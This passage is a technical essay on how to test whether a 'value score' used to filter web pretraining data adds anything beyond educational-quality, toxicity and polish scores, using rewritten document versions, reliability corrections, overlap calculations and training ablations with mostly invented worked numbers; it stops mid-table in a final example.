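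To measure the effect of using one prompt or two, the tester can score a few hundred documents both ways and have people rate them too. If the correlation between value and educational quality is 0.62 with one prompt and 0.45 with two, the difference is due to the prompt. The human ratings then show whether separating the prompts made the value score less accurate.

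## Editing documents to see what moves the score

Suppose a value score and an educational score still correlate at 0.50 after a tester has allowed for noise and shared annotators. Good values and good teaching may occur together on the web, because people who write careful lessons also tend to be considerate. Or the scorer may mistake one for the other, for example by rating polished pages as kinder than they are. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so the tester can't use it to tell which is right.

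*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. If the negative replies in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, the difference in average score combines the effects of typos and sentiment. A larger dataset would only make the estimate of that combined effect more precise.

Editing a page can show whether its value score depends on the prose itself or on other qualities that may accompany polished prose on the web. If a tester changes only the prose and the score rises, the scorer is responding to the prose.

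### Four versions of each document

The tester rewrites each document in four versions, which endorse either good or bad values in either polished or plain prose. For a page about a besieged town, two versions argue for letting food through and two for starving the inhabitants. One of each pair is well organised and the other is clumsy. The subject, facts and approximate length stay the same. Suppose that the average value scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, are as follows:

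| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Bad values | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The effect of values is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

(4.2 + 3.4) / 2 − (2.6 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.7.

The effect of polish is the average of the left column minus the average of the right:

(4.2 + 2.6) / 2 − (3.4 + 1.6) / 2 = 0.9.

This invented scorer responds to values, but polish affects its scores more than half as much as values do. Polish adds 0.8 points to good pages and 1.0 to bad ones. If it added nothing to good pages and 1.8 to bad ones, the average would still be 0.9, but the scorer would be overrating well-written cruelty in particular. The tester should therefore report all four scores as well as the two effects.

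A modest sample is enough, because comparing versions of the same document removes differences between topics. If the effect of values has a standard deviation of 1 point across documents, 200 documents (800 texts) give a standard error of 0.07 points.

The tester should also write down which of the comparison scores ought to change, as Hu and colleagues did for their edits, and then run those scores on the same texts. A readability score should change when an edit polishes the writing, but not when it changes only the values expressed. An educational score may reasonably change with polish too, since the prompt Penedo and colleagues used gives credit for a clear and consistent writing style.

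#### Checking the edits blind

An edit may fail to change its target, or may change something else as well. To check for this, people who don't know how the tester edited a text should rate its values and polish. The tester should then drop any set in which an edit missed its target or changed both values and polish.

Chen and colleagues used a blind check of this kind in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, which tests whether language models can detect when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Three people compared each original sentence with its edited version without knowing which was which. Of the 288 edits meant to strengthen or widen a claim, a majority of the three confirmed 246, so about one in seven failed. The team also used models from different families to write the edits, check them and judge the results, so that one model's weaknesses wouldn't affect every step.

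#### A small experiment with morals and grammar

*Value Entanglement* crosses morality with grammar in a similar way, but in single sentences. It takes 17 sentences about actions, from very immoral to very moral, and writes four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. One goes from "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" to "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". Between these two versions, people's grammar ratings fell from 8.88 to -7.00 on a scale from -10 to 10, while their moral ratings hardly changed, from 9.05 to 8.66.

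The models' moral ratings were similarly unaffected by grammar. Moral ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and only about 0.05 with people's grammar ratings. However, its own grammar ratings correlated at more than 0.4 with people's moral ratings. For example, it gave a grammar rating of -3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop.

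This is reassuring about value scores, at least for grammatical errors, but less so about comparison scores, because a model that rates cruel sentences as ungrammatical might also rate cruel pages as unreadable. However, grammar ratings from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's moral ratings. These sentences don't test structure, tone or vocabulary, which are also part of a whole document's polish.

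### Rewriting web pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, ran a much larger experiment that varied only presentation. They had Qwen 2.5 72B, a large language model, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. The prompt required it to keep all facts, names and dates, add nothing new, and stay within about 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three educational-quality classifiers: the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two from Nvidia's NemoCurator tools.

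| Classifier | Mean, original | Mean, Wikipedia style | Share that newly passes a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract puts the share of reversed FineWeb-Edu decisions at about 7%, while the body gives the 6% in the table. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If it keeps a similar share of documents, rewriting the whole corpus would enlarge the kept set by more than half. At a stricter cut-off of 4, about 1% of the rewritten documents wrongly pass the filter.

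Scores rose by an average of 0.30 points, but the change varied widely between documents. A personal review of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, and a post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from -0.04 to 1.79. A classroom activity about binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell to 4.15.

To see whether the effect depends on subject, the researchers sampled 20,000 documents from each of 26 domains and scored them with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The rewritten versions scored higher on average in every domain. The effect was particularly large for books and literature, where the 25th percentile score of the rewritten documents was nearly as high as the median score of the originals.

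The agreement between the three classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three use the same embedding model and may have inherited the same sensitivity to style from it.

#### What the human ratings add

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested whether the problem starts with the large model whose ratings the classifiers are trained to predict. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which suggests that the large model's ratings are too high.

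This gap probably doesn't apply to ordinary pages, because the researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting. They also spread the sample evenly across the language model's scores. Most web pages score low, so an even spread contains unusually many high scores, and some of those will be high by mistake. People would then give lower scores than the model did, even if the model didn't generally overrate documents.

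The paper doesn't compare people's ratings of the original and rewritten versions either. A teacher might find the Wikipedia version of some pages more useful, and the prompt gives credit for coherence, so some of the 0.30-point rise may be correct. A 2.24-point rise is harder to defend for a tea review that teaches nothing new.

### How shared style can create a correlation

If both the educational score and the value score rise with polish, they will correlate even if good values and good teaching are unrelated. Suppose that half of all pages are polished, and that polish is unrelated to a page's values and to what it teaches. Let polish add 0.9 points to the value score, as in the invented example, and 0.30 to the educational score, as Wikipedia style does on average. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation that polish creates is

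0.9 × 0.30 × 0.25 ≈ 0.07,

where 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no attribute that half of the pages have. This is a small part of a correlation of 0.50. But pages on the web probably differ in style by more than a single round of reformatting can change. If polish added 1.2 points to the educational score, the correlation would be 0.27, or more than half of 0.50.

The tester can measure how much of the overlap comes from style by rewriting a random sample of pages in one style and correlating the two scores again. If the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.30, differences in style probably caused much of the overlap. If it stays at 0.50, the tester has to look for another cause, such as topic or a real link between values and teaching.

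### Stability and response

An average effect doesn't show how often an edit changes a filter's decision. Chen and colleagues turn their two requirements for a valid judge into measures that do. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and let T(x) be the same text after an edit. Then

- stability S is the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x) when the edit is irrelevant to what the judge is rating;
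- response R is the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the correct verdict.

For a value filter, the verdict is whether to keep a page. Edits to polish measure stability, and edits to values measure response. Applying several cut-offs to the four invented scores gives these results:

| Cut-off | Versions kept | Stability | Response | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
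| 2 | All except plain-bad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Polished-good and plain-good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | Polished-good only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average of stability and response can't replace the two separate numbers. At a cut-off of 1, the filter keeps everything, so it is perfectly stable but useless. At 2, it removes the plain defence of starvation but keeps the polished one. At 3.5, it removes the clumsy plea for mercy. All three cut-offs give an average of 0.5. A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would also average 0.5, with a stability of 0 and a response of 1. Giving stability more weight than response wouldn't help, because a judge that never changes its verdict would then score even higher.

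The same scorer can also look perfect or poor depending on the cut-off, so Chen and colleagues asked each model for a graded score, applied the cut-offs themselves, and compared models at settings where stability was at least 0.90. Across seven language models, stability averaged 0.945 and response only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest response, at 0.561, which means its verdict stayed the same after more than two in five of the edits that should have changed it. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a stability of 0.979 and a response of 0.093, so its verdict changed after fewer than one in ten of those edits.

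These figures concern exaggerated scientific claims, and value scorers may do better or worse. The models detected only 21% of edits that removed a hedge, compared with 44.5% of those that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all". Removing a hedge can also change the values a document expresses, as when "starving the town may be justified" becomes "starving the town is justified". A scorer that missed such changes would have trouble distinguishing someone who raises an argument from someone who endorses it.

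Response can also look low because the filter's verdict is too coarse to reflect some changes in score. An edit that lowers a value score from 4.5 to 3.2 doesn't change the verdict if the cut-off is 3. The tester should therefore report the average effects on the score alongside stability and response.

### Rewrites that change the meaning by accident

All of these tests depend on edits that change only what the tester intended, and language models do not reliably make such edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models often changed the conclusion. One student had written that the perks of these cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed this claim, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh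 the benefits.

Changes in tone and point of view are harder to notice. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The models' general revisions increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%.

Changes in polish or mood could each move a document's value score. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models rate a situation as more morally acceptable when a positive emotion is added to it, and less acceptable when a negative one is added. These additions reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements, and smaller models were more susceptible. If a polished version also sounds more cheerful, the tester may attribute the effect of mood to polish.

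*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas are fairly robust to surface changes but highly sensitive to point of view. Rewriting a document in Wikipedia style often changes its point of view. In the tea review, "I" became "a user", and the reviewer's opinions became things that "the user described". The same rewrite would turn "they deserved to starve" into "the author states that they deserved to starve", which reports the view without endorsing it. A value score should change in response, so the tester would be wrong to count that change as instability.

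Filler can add a claim to a sentence. Chen and colleagues' model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something that wasn't in the evidence. In the first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, most readers saw a change in the strength of the claim in 67.4% of cases. Three rewordings of the prompt didn't fix this. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list reduced the share to 10.9%. The readers still disagreed about whether adding detail changes a claim, so the team excluded both padding and elaboration from its results.

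#### Rewriting twice

Some side effects cancel out if the tester rewrites a text twice. Reber and colleagues demonstrate this with film reviews by testing whether starting with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored -7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to -5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that the first letter changes the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at -5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, correctly shows that the first letter has no effect.

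In the four-version design, the tester can get a similar benefit by having the same model write all four versions, rather than using the original page as one of them. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues only about $60.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same side changes in both directions, which is doubtful for values. A model trained to be harmless may soften a cruel argument or add a disclaimer, but it has no similar reason to weaken a kind one. The bad versions would then be less bad than intended, and the scorer would seem to respond less to values than it does. The method also assumes that a side change adds the same amount to the score whatever the page's values. The invented scores depart from this slightly, since polish adds 0.8 points to good pages and 1.0 to bad ones. People can write a few dozen of the sets by hand, and if values and polish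 have similar effects in those sets to the ones they have in the model-written sets, the rewriting model probably isn't causing them.

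## Measuring what the value score adds and which documents it changes

Editing documents shows what can change a value score, but not how much of the score's variation across a real corpus repeats what other scores already measure. To measure this overlap, a tester can try to predict the value score from everything else known about each document. The variation left unexplained limits what the value score can add, which psychologists call its incremental validity. Because a filter uses the score only at a cut-off, the tester also has to count the documents whose selection a value filter would change.

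### Predicting the value score from the other scores

The tester fits a model that predicts each document's value score from its scores for educational quality, toxicity, safety, sentiment, readability and formality. The model also uses the document's topic, length and type of source, such as a forum, shop or news site. The leftover is the actual value score minus the predicted one. If the model predicts +2 for a page that scores +6, the leftover is +4.

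The tester has to measure the fit on documents that the model wasn't trained on. With 1,000 documents and 150 useless predictors (easily reached with 100 topics), an ordinary regression would seem to explain about 15% of the variance in its own training data. It's also best to hold out whole websites, because a model trained on half of a site's pages can learn the site's usual score and apply it to the other half.

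A straight-line model would miss some of the overlap. Suppose half of the pages are about war, and sentiment and value have a correlation of -0.6 on those pages and 0.6 on the rest, with the same averages and spreads in both halves. A straight line through all the pages predicts none of the variance in value, while a model that lets the effect of sentiment depend on topic predicts 36% of it. The straight-line model would leave that 36% in the leftover, where it would look like something the value score adds. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, can fit curves and interactions like this one without the tester specifying them.

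The tester should fit the model twice, first with the comparison scores alone and then with topic, length and source added. If the predicted share rises from 40% to 49%, the extra 9 points are variation that a developer's existing quality and toxicity filters don't capture, although a simple topic filter might.

Neither fit can show why the scores overlap, and a simple correlation can't either. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the statistics are the same whichever of two related measures influences the other.

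### How much of the leftover is signal

Suppose that the value score has a reliability of 0.70 and that the full model predicts 49% of its variance on held-out documents. The variance then splits into three parts:

- 49% that the other scores and document features predict;
- 70% − 49% = 21% that is reliable but not predicted;
- 100% − 70% = 30% that is noise.

The leftover is the last two parts together, or 51% of the variance. About 41% of the leftover (21 / 51) is signal.

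This share depends heavily on the reliability estimate. Of the 51 points, 11 (22%) would be signal if the reliability were 0.60, and 31 (61%) if it were 0.80. A tester who is unsure which reliability is right therefore can't say whether the leftover is mostly noise.

As a check, the tester can score the documents a second time and subtract the same predictions from both sets of value scores. The two sets of leftovers should correlate at about 0.41.

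### Why noisy comparison scores leave false leftovers

The 21% may still contain nothing new. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows why, using simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 simulated days they had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to -0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales falsely seemed to predict deaths 92% of the time, because they carried some information about temperature that the ratings missed.

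Educational and toxicity scores are noisy controls too. Suppose a value score and an educational score measure the same attribute, each with a reliability of 0.70. Their correlation is √(0.70 × 0.70) = 0.70, so the educational score predicts 0.70², or 49%, of the variance in the value score. This gives the same split as before, with 21% of the variance reliable but not predicted, even though the value score is completely redundant.

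Repeating only the value scores wouldn't reveal this, because the educational score's errors would be the same both times and the two sets of leftovers would still correlate at 0.41. The tester also needs a second educational score with unrelated errors. In the redundant case, the correlation would then drop to about 0.12.

More data makes the false result more convincing. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test would find that a measure adds something when in fact the control accounts for everything. The rate should be 5%:

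| Observations | Strength of the correlations involved | False results, reliability 0.8 | False results, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The rate rises down the table even as the correlations weaken. A tester with 30,000 scored web pages could easily find a "statistically significant" contribution from a value score that adds nothing.

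It's also weak evidence that the value and toxicity scores are distinct if each helps to predict some third thing, such as whether people think a page belongs in a training corpus. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that, with only 300 observations, two measures of the same attribute would both seem to contribute more than 65% of the time if each had a reliability of 0.8 and the attribute had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome.

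#### Correcting for noise in the comparison scores

With a single comparison score, the tester can divide the predicted variance by that score's reliability. This is the correction for attenuation again, applied to one side:

| Assumed reliability of the comparison score | Predicted share after correction | Reliable remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 49% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 54% | 16% |
| 0.80 | 61% | 9% |
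| 0.70 | 70% | 0% |

With several comparison scores, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which treats each score as a noisy measure of a hidden attribute and estimates how those attributes are related. If the tester has two or more measures of educational quality, the model can estimate their noise. With only one, the tester has to assume how reliable it is and check whether the conclusion holds across a range of plausible values.

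They tried this on 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires. Three traits, including extraversion, appear in both questionnaires and are supposed to be the same. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of each trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting the 60 kinds of behaviour studied, but in the structural models they almost never did.

The correction requires more data. In simulations where the measures overlapped strongly, detecting a small real contribution (a partial correlation of 0.1) with 80% probability took about 800 observations when the control was measured perfectly, 1,600 when its reliability was 0.8, and probably tens of thousands when it was 0.4. A language model can score that many documents, which is too many for a panel of readers.

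An estimate of a comparison score's reliability must also account for errors that repeat on every run. The tester therefore can't get this estimate by running the FineWeb-Edu classifier twice, because both runs would give identical scores.

A developer who only wants a better filter may not care whether the value score is distinct from the educational score. If two scores measure the same attribute with a reliability of 0.70 each and their errors are unrelated, averaging them raises the reliability to 0.82. A redundant value score could therefore improve the choice of which documents to keep, but only by improving the educational filter, and a second educational score would work as well.

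### Reading the documents with the largest leftovers

Statistics can show that a leftover is reliable, but people have to read the documents to find out what it measures. From a sample of 10,000 documents, the tester could take the 100 with the largest positive leftovers and the 100 with the largest negative ones. The two groups should have similar predicted scores, so that readers aren't comparing polished pages with clumsy ones. The tester then mixes the documents, hides their scores, and has several readers rate each one for values and, separately, for educational quality and toxicity.

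The readers will find a smaller difference than the scores suggest, because the most extreme leftovers are largely due to chance. If leftovers follow a bell curve and make up 51% of the value score's variance, the top 1% average about 1.9 standard deviations of that score. About 41% of the leftover variance is signal, so the real excess is about 0.8 standard deviations. The readers should then find a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations between the top and bottom 1%, compared with 3.8 in the scores. With 100 documents per group, they would have little trouble detecting it.

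If the readers rate the positive group higher for values but about the same on everything else, the leftover measures something that the comparison scores miss. The clumsy but kind blog post should be in the positive group, and the polished defence of persecution in the negative one. If the positive group is more educational than its scores indicated, the leftover is at least partly the false kind that Westfall and Yarkoni describe.

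If the readers find no difference, the tester should look for another feature that the positive group shares. For example, the group may contain many sermons, and the scorer may be responding to religious vocabulary. The tester can then add that feature to the model, refit it and see how much of the leftover remains.

Common Crawl proposes a similar use of disagreement for its own web annotations. It suggests improving both a search-engine-style ranking of websites and GneissWeb, a set of quality annotations, by looking at websites that score high on one and low on the other.

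### How much two kept sets overlap

The variance split treats the whole range of scores equally, but a filter acts only at its cut-off. Suppose that a developer can keep the top 10% of one million documents by either value or educational quality. If both scores follow a joint bell curve, a document must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above average to be kept. The share of documents common to both kept sets is

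P(value > 1.28 and educational > 1.28) / 0.10,

which a computer can calculate for any correlation:

| Correlation | Share of each kept set that is in both | Documents that one filter keeps and the other drops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 78,000 |
| 0.6 | 39% | 61,000 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 44,000 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 31,000 |

If two filters each keep 10% of the corpus and their scores are unrelated, they would share 10% of the documents they keep. Even at a correlation of 0.9, which most researchers would consider close to redundant, switching from one filter to the other replaces nearly a third of the kept documents. The overlap grows with a looser cut-off. If each filter kept half of the corpus, the two sets would share 86% of their documents at the same correlation.

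These differences may be due to noise in the value score rather than to values. If the score has a reliability of 0.70, two separate runs of the same scorer share only 47% of the documents in their top 10%. An overlap of 39% between an educational filter and the value filter is not far below that. The tester should report both overlaps.

Real scores rarely follow a bell curve, and many documents will have a value score of exactly 0, so it's better to count the overlap directly once the scores exist. Before then, the table can help judge whether filtering by value score could keep a different set of documents at a given correlation.

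#### How far quality classifiers agree

The overlap between two quality filters gives some idea of what to expect. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one from DCLM, another filtered web dataset. The DCLM classifier selects text that resembles instructions with answers and popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply. On one snapshot of Common Crawl, at least one of the classifiers selected 11.4 million documents as high quality, but both selected only 10.1% of these, or 22% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's choices and 16% of the DCLM classifier's. On the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the two classifiers' scores would produce this overlap.

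Two filters built for similar purposes can keep mostly different documents, as with the harm classifiers. A value filter that shares only 22% of the documents it keeps with an educational filter therefore does not necessarily measure anything new.

Training on different documents also doesn't necessarily produce a very different model. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on text chosen by different classifiers, and the average score on nine benchmarks was 59.0% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 58.4% with the DCLM classifier. Those benchmarks tested common sense and reasoning, so training runs would be needed to find out whether the same holds for a model's values.

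### Counting removals after the other filters

A developer who is considering a value filter almost certainly has quality and toxicity filters already. The useful count is therefore the number of documents that the value filter would remove after those have run. In this invented example, 60,000 of one million documents express bad values:

| Stage | Documents left | Documents left that express bad values |
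|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000,000 | 60,000 |
| After the toxicity filter | 990,000 | 51,000 |
| After the educational filter | 98,000 | 1,500 |

On the original corpus, a perfect value filter would remove 60,000 documents. The toxicity filter misses 85% of these, but the educational filter removes nearly all of the ones it misses, mostly because they teach nothing. That leaves only 1,500 documents for the value filter to remove, which is 1.5% of the remaining corpus and one-fortieth of the original count. These documents may still be important, because they are instructive, courteous pages that promote bad values.

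The final corpus doesn't depend on the order of the filters if each has a fixed cut-off, since a document has to pass all three. The order does change how many of the removals are credited to each filter. Running the value filter last takes less compute, because it has to score 98,000 documents instead of a million.

Order does matter if a filter removes a fixed percentage of the documents that reach it. A value filter that cuts the bottom 6% would remove 60,000 documents if it ran first. If it ran last, it would remove 5,880, of which at least 4,380 would be harmless pages.

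Wrong removals also matter more when the value filter runs after the other filters. Suppose it catches 80% of the bad documents and wrongly removes 1% of the others. On the full corpus, it removes 48,000 bad documents and 9,400 harmless ones, so 84% of its removals are correct. After the other filters, it removes 1,200 bad documents and 965 harmless ones, so only 55% are correct. A scorer that did well on a random sample of the web could therefore be barely worth using on filtered text. The tester should have people read a sample of the documents that only the value filter removes.

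The count also depends on how strict the quality filter is. Su and colleagues argue that removing about 90% of the data, as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM do, leaves too little unique text for long training runs. If the educational filter in the example kept three-quarters of the corpus, it might leave 30,000 documents that express bad values, 20 times as many for the value filter to catch.

Choosing sources also filters a corpus. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) built a corpus from the websites of German academic institutions without applying a safety filter. An automatic annotator flagged safety concerns in 0.1% of its German documents, compared with 4% of documents in two general German web corpora. The academic corpus therefore probably contains little openly harmful text for a value filter to remove.

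They also report that documents with safety concerns in FineWeb2-DE, one of the two general corpora, contain 32.8 billion of its 381.5 billion tokens, or 8.6%. That is about twice the share of documents with such concerns, so these documents must be longer than average. Counting documents instead of tokens would therefore understate how much of the corpus's text they make up.

### What a quality filter leaves behind

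Documents selected for quality still differ in other ways. *propella-1* shows this directly with an audit of Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues' dataset of web documents sorted into five quality tiers. The audit covered 10,000 documents from each tier, annotated for properties such as information density, commercial bias and content safety. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the top tier still included documents that were mostly marketing, contained little information or were incomplete.

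Part of this variation comes from how Su and colleagues built the tiers. They used the DCLM classifier and two others that predict educational ratings from different language models. Each classifier sorted all documents into 20 equal groups, and a document's final score was the highest of its three group numbers, so a document needed a top score from only one classifier to reach the top tier. That tier would have held 5% of documents if the three classifiers had agreed completely, and about 14% if their scores had been unrelated. It holds 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests limited agreement, although longer documents could also have raised the share. A tier that required all three classifiers to agree might be more uniform.

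Annotation errors could explain some of the rest. If the annotator mistook 3% of ordinary pages for heavy marketing, about 300 of the 10,000 top-tier documents would seem to be marketing even if none were. *propella-1* measured accuracy on 3,000 documents by comparing its models' annotations with those of Gemini 3 Pro, a large Google model, rather than with human annotations. The best model scored 0.779 on a combined measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect. The paper acknowledges that its models and Gemini could share biases.

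The team also hadn't tested whether filtering with these annotations improves a trained model, which they call the most important next step. None of the 18 properties is a value score. Commercial bias and content safety are the closest, but even an honest advertisement has a strong commercial bias, and a polite defence of persecution may contain nothing that the safety rubric covers. The audit makes it plausible that documents that pass a quality filter still differ in values, but it didn't measure those differences.

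### How Laguna's developers chose their ratings

Poolside had to deal with overlapping ratings when it selected web text for its Laguna coding models. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company annotated the documents with propella and used principal component analysis to choose a less correlated subset of the ratings. This method reduces many ratings to a few weighted combinations that capture most of their variation. Ratings that contribute heavily to the same combination are largely redundant, so a developer can drop some of them.

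The dimensions that Poolside found useful include content quality, educational value, information density, content integrity, content ratio (how much of the page is content rather than menus) and commercial bias. Poolside combined its chosen ratings into one score and used that score to remove 25.8% of web documents outright. The new approach also recovered roughly 34% of the high-quality documents that Poolside's older rules and word-based classifiers had excluded.

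A developer could apply the same analysis to a value score, but should first rescale every rating to the same variance. If a value rating flags 4% of documents and is otherwise neutral, its variance is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.04, while an ordinary five-point rating might have a variance of 1. Without rescaling, the analysis would tend to give the value rating little weight because of its low variance, even if it didn't overlap with the others.

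Poolside also divided the remaining documents into groups by score. It used blind comparisons between pairs of documents near each candidate boundary to place the boundaries where documents on either side differed noticeably in expected usefulness. Readers could test a value filter's cut-off in a similar way, by comparing pages just above and just below it. If they can't tell which page expresses better values, the exact position of the cut-off is arbitrary.

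Laguna's training mix doesn't have a simple kept set, because Poolside sampled more often from the higher groups and less often from the lower ones. The tester can still measure the overlap between two such mixes. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of document *i* in each mix, the overlap is

Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ).

For two kept sets of equal size, this gives the same answer as counting the shared documents.

### Running the test on open annotations

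Anyone can now run much of this test with comparison scores that are already public. *propella-1* provides annotations for about three billion documents, each with an identifier that links it to the original text. A tester could draw 50,000 documents, match them with their annotations, score them for values and fit the prediction model. The annotations cover educational value, writing quality and safety, as well as length, type of content and business sector, which can stand in for topic. The tester would have to add scores for toxicity, sentiment, readability and formality, all of which take little compute.

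The annotations include 156 million English documents from Nemotron-CC, all from its high-quality part, so range restriction would distort any conclusion about the web as a whole. The German collections are broader, with 496 million documents from FineWeb-2 and 645 million from HPLT 3.0, but using them would require a value scorer that works in German.

The tester could also annotate a new, unfiltered English sample. The largest propella model processes a million documents in about 10 hours on one H100 data-centre GPU, so 100,000 documents would take about an hour.

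Propella produces all 18 annotations in one response, which may create a halo effect among them, and a single educational rating per document isn't enough to estimate how noisy that rating is. The tester can also score each document with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two educational classifiers that Su and colleagues released. These are regressions on text embeddings, while propella is a language model that reads the document, so its errors should be at least partly independent of theirs. With several measures of educational quality per document, a structural model can estimate the noise in the comparison scores instead of assuming it.

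## Testing whether value filtering changes the trained model

Suppose a developer adds a value filter to its existing quality and toxicity filters, and the resulting model behaves better than the previous one. The values may not be the cause, because the filter also changed other things that could have improved the model's behaviour. The remaining documents may be better written and less toxic, with more lessons and less celebrity gossip. The corpus is also smaller, so the model either learns from less text or sees some of it more often.

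Scores on documents can't show which change mattered. The developer has to train several models whose training data differ in known ways.

### Which models to train

Suppose that the value filter removes the lowest-scoring 20% of the documents that pass the quality and toxicity filters. These runs would separate the main explanations:

| Run | Training documents | What the run helps to rule out |
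|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All that pass the quality and toxicity filters | Effects of the existing filters |
| Value filter | Baseline without the 20% lowest in value | (the run under test) |
| Random removal | Baseline without a random 20% | Effects of having less data |
| Stricter educational filter | Baseline without the 20% lowest in educational quality | Effects of educational quality and related topics |
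| Matched pair (two runs) | High-value documents in one, low-value documents in the other, with similar comparison scores | Effects of all the comparison scores |

Every model should have the same design, train on the same number of tokens, and receive identical post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to act as an assistant. If post-training differed, extra safety examples at that stage could explain a difference between the models.

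Giving two models the same post-training can still favour one of them. Minder and colleagues taught some models a constitution's values during pretraining, and this helped on moral dilemmas only if the post-training examples expressed those values in a similar way. A tester should therefore also test each model before post-training, and try more than one kind of post-training.

The test of behaviour also needs to be independent of the value scorer. If the same language model rates the documents and grades the trained model's answers, a bias towards polished prose could affect both. The filter would select polished pages, the trained model would write polished answers, and the grader would give them high scores for considerateness even if they were not considerate.

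#### Keeping the amount of training equal

Researchers have made up for removed documents in different ways. Minder and colleagues left the documents in place but masked them, so the model didn't learn to predict their text. Every model saw the same batches in the same order, but the filtered model learned from fewer tokens.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) replaced the documents they filtered out with random repeats of the remaining ones. The filtered and unfiltered models both trained on 500 billion tokens, but only 453.5 billion of the filtered model's tokens were unique.

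A developer with enough spare text can instead add new documents that pass the filter, which keeps both the total amount of text and the amount of unique text the same. The random-removal run should use whichever method the developer chooses.

#### Matching high-value and low-value documents

For each high-value document, the tester looks for a low-value one with nearly the same educational quality, toxicity, safety, sentiment, readability, formality, topic and length. The tester might pair a polished plea for tolerance with an equally polished defence of persecution, and leaves out documents without a close match.

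Close matches on all eight features will be rare. Dividing each feature into five bands would give 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. A common solution is to fit a model that uses all eight features to estimate the probability that a document belongs to the high-value group. The tester then pairs documents with similar probabilities and checks that the two groups have similar averages on every feature.

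Noise in the comparison scores can leave a hidden difference. Suppose that high-value documents have an average educational score of 3, low-value documents have an average of 1, and the score has a reliability of 0.70 within each group. The tester pairs two documents that both score 2. The best estimates of their true educational quality are

- high-value document: 3 + 0.70 × (2 − 3) = 2.3;
- low-value document: 1 + 0.70 × (2 − 1) = 1.7.

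The high-value document is probably still the more educational one, by 0.6 points. Averaging several educational classifiers with unrelated errors would reduce this gap.

The matched runs also exaggerate the contrast that a filter would create, because one model is trained only on high-value documents and the other only on low-value ones. A difference between the models would show that the value score measures something that affects training and that the comparison scores don't measure, but not how much a realistic filter would help.

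### A six-point gain that shrinks to one

In this invented example, the developer asks each model 1,000 questions about everyday conflicts and counts how often it chooses the considerate option:

| Run | Considerate choices |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% |
| Random removal | 60% |
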